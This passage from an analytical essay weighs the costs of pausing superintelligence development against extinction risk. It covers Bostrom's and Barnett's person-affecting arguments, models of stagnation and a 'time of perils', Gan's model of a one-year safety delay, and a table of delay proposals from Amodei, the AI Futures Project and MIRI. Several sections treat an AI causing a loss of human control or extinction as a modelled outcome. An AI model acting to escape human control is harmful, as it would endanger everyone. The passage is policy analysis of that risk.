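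Häggström also thinks the calculation leaves out much of what living people want. They care about future generations, and few would accept a large chance of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He guesses that most wouldn't accept even a 1% chance. He hasn't tested this, but 1% seems much closer to ordinary attitudes than 97%.

Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks requiring everyone on Earth to agree may be too much, since it would amount to a ban, so he would ask for a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence. A freeze raises a similar problem, because patients who might have lived haven't agreed to wait. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch, while young and healthy people can more easily wait. Even so, people can end a freeze later if it is a mistake,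 whereas extinction is permanent.

Barnett, who made the comparison with pausing electricity, defends Bostrom's focus on living people. He argues that if every possible future person counts, the billions alive today barely matter, and he rejects any moral view with that result. He also doubts that most people care much about the distant future, since they are having fewer children and governments spend little on it. Those choices are evidence about how people rank their own families and budgets, but they don't show that people would be indifferent to the end of humanity.

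Barnett also compares blocking medical progress by law to holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation. One critic replied that the disease kills the patient, and that failing to speed up a cure isn't the same as doing harm. The analogy also leaves out the danger to everyone else in the hospital. Barnett concedes that his case for speeding up AI depends largely on the risk being low. So his disagreement with MIRI is largely about how dangerous superintelligence is, and the moral argument about future people matters less than it first seems.

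### A freeze that ends and a freeze that doesn't

People who care most about the distant future can accept a long delay but would consider a permanent one a disaster. Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* lists permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches the level of technology it could have, as an existential catastrophe along with extinction. By that standard, Tegmark's Gatekeeper, which stops a rival superintelligence but also ends technological progress, would cause one existential catastrophe to prevent another.

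A temporary freeze could become permanent, for instance if the authorities keep renewing it. Suppose superintelligence built now has a 20% chance of causing extinction and a freeze would halve that. If a permanent freeze is as bad as extinction, the freeze does more harm than good once the chance of it becoming permanent exceeds about 11%. If a permanent freeze would destroy only half the value of the future, the limit rises to 25%. Most people would probably choose a limit at least that high, since billions of people living as we do now is much better than nobody living.

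Stagnation could also lead to extinction by a slower route. Jones summarises this argument from Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). Humanity may be in a "time of perils", when it is advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on protection. Faster growth could carry it through that period sooner. Growiec and Prettner give the formula behind the argument:

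yearly danger = constant × consumption^ε × (share of output consumed)^β

Danger rises with consumption and falls as a larger share of output goes to protection. The exponents ε and β set how strongly it responds to each factor. As in Jones's work, people value life more relative to another dollar of consumption as they get richer, so they choose to spend more on safety. The danger rises at first and can later fall towards zero. If growth stopped near the peak, danger would stay near its highest level indefinitely.

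Small yearly risks add up if they never fall. Suppose nuclear war, engineered viruses and other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year while technology stands still. The chance of extinction is then 2% over 20 years, about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years, so a permanent freeze would probably end in extinction anyway. A 20-year freeze would be worth that 2% risk if it cut the risk from AI by more than 2 percentage points.

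The argument is harder to apply to AI, because AI could itself be the greatest danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of having a technology, which builds up over time, from the danger of advancing to the next one. A pause stops the second danger while it lasts, but the first continues. When development resumes, people face the same dangerous step, unless they have learned how to take it more safely. Aschenbrenner and Trammell's argument is therefore strong against stopping forever, but weaker against waiting a few decades if safety research progresses in that time.

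### One year, ten years or several decades

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the shortest delay. Gan reports Amodei's argument that slowing the growth of AI's abilities could give researchers "a year or two" to work on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, to study how models work inside, and to test them.

Gan models how much a one-year delay could achieve. He uses the AI Futures Project's example, in which a full-speed race from AI that automates programming to AI that beats top experts takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in a loss of human control. In his model, a laboratory first spends a year using all its computers for safety research, then follows the original schedule. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, it can do the originally scheduled research with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the spare chips for more safety research.

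To keep the danger below roughly 1% a month, the laboratory has to make its final model about 57 times safer, which means halving the danger 5.8 times. Each halving takes at least 2.9 months, so the work takes about 17 of the 30 months available. Even if safety research is much less productive than Gan's central estimate, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers have no service for the first two years and lose 13% of its value over five years. At the central estimate, 7.5 months of safety research would keep the danger under the limit, and customers would lose only 4.1%.

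These results look very favourable to a short pause, but nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, and Gan chose his figure to fit the AI Futures Project's judgments. His method also relies on chips continuing to improve or multiply, so a hardware freeze would remove the spare computing that keeps the losses from a pause small. In Gan's separate model of a pause between rivals, a leading country could pause alone for about 12 months before the follower overtook it, largely because he assumed that catching up takes that long. A pause much longer than Amodei's would therefore need an agreement.

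The AI Futures Project proposed such an agreement in July 2026. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* describes a "verified slowdown" in which several companies in several countries develop AI slowly and openly, sharing almost everything except the models' weights. The group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers."

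The economic figures support him. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would still roughly double every year under Plan A, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. These forecasts clearly assume that very powerful AI would be in use throughout. Plan A is therefore a slower way to build superintelligence, and its cost can't be compared directly with the cost of freezing AI at today's level.

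MIRI wants much longer. Scher and colleagues think safety researchers may need decades, because they don't expect people to survive a failed attempt and learn from it. Their colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty with no end date. Bostrom notes that they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, perhaps after genetic engineering has produced exceptionally intelligent people to work on the problem. Those people would first have to be born and grow up, which alone would take over 20 years.

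The break-even is a rough estimate of how much each delay would have to achieve to be worthwhile, assuming that only living people count and that superintelligence would otherwise have ended all deaths immediately.

| Delay | Who proposes it | Deaths during the delay | Cut in extinction risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 years | Amodei | 60 to 120 million | 0.75 to 1.5 points |
| 10 years | AI Futures Project | 600 million | 7.5 points |
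| 30 years, as an example of "decades" | MIRI | 1.8 billion | 22.5 points |

Each proposal passes this test on its supporters' own estimates. A ten-year delay is easily worthwhile for someone who expects a 75% chance of catastrophe, and MIRI, which thinks extinction is likely by default, could accept 30 years. But someone who puts the risk at 10% would support Amodei's delay if it reduced the risk even modestly, the AI Futures Project's only if it removed three-quarters of the risk, and MIRI's only if they gave considerable weight to future generations. Delay also becomes harder to justify as safety research slows down. If most of the easy progress came in the first few years, another 60 million lives would still be lost in the tenth year, and the risk might fall very little. A treaty would therefore need a way to end when further research no longer justified the delay, as well as when the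 research succeeded.
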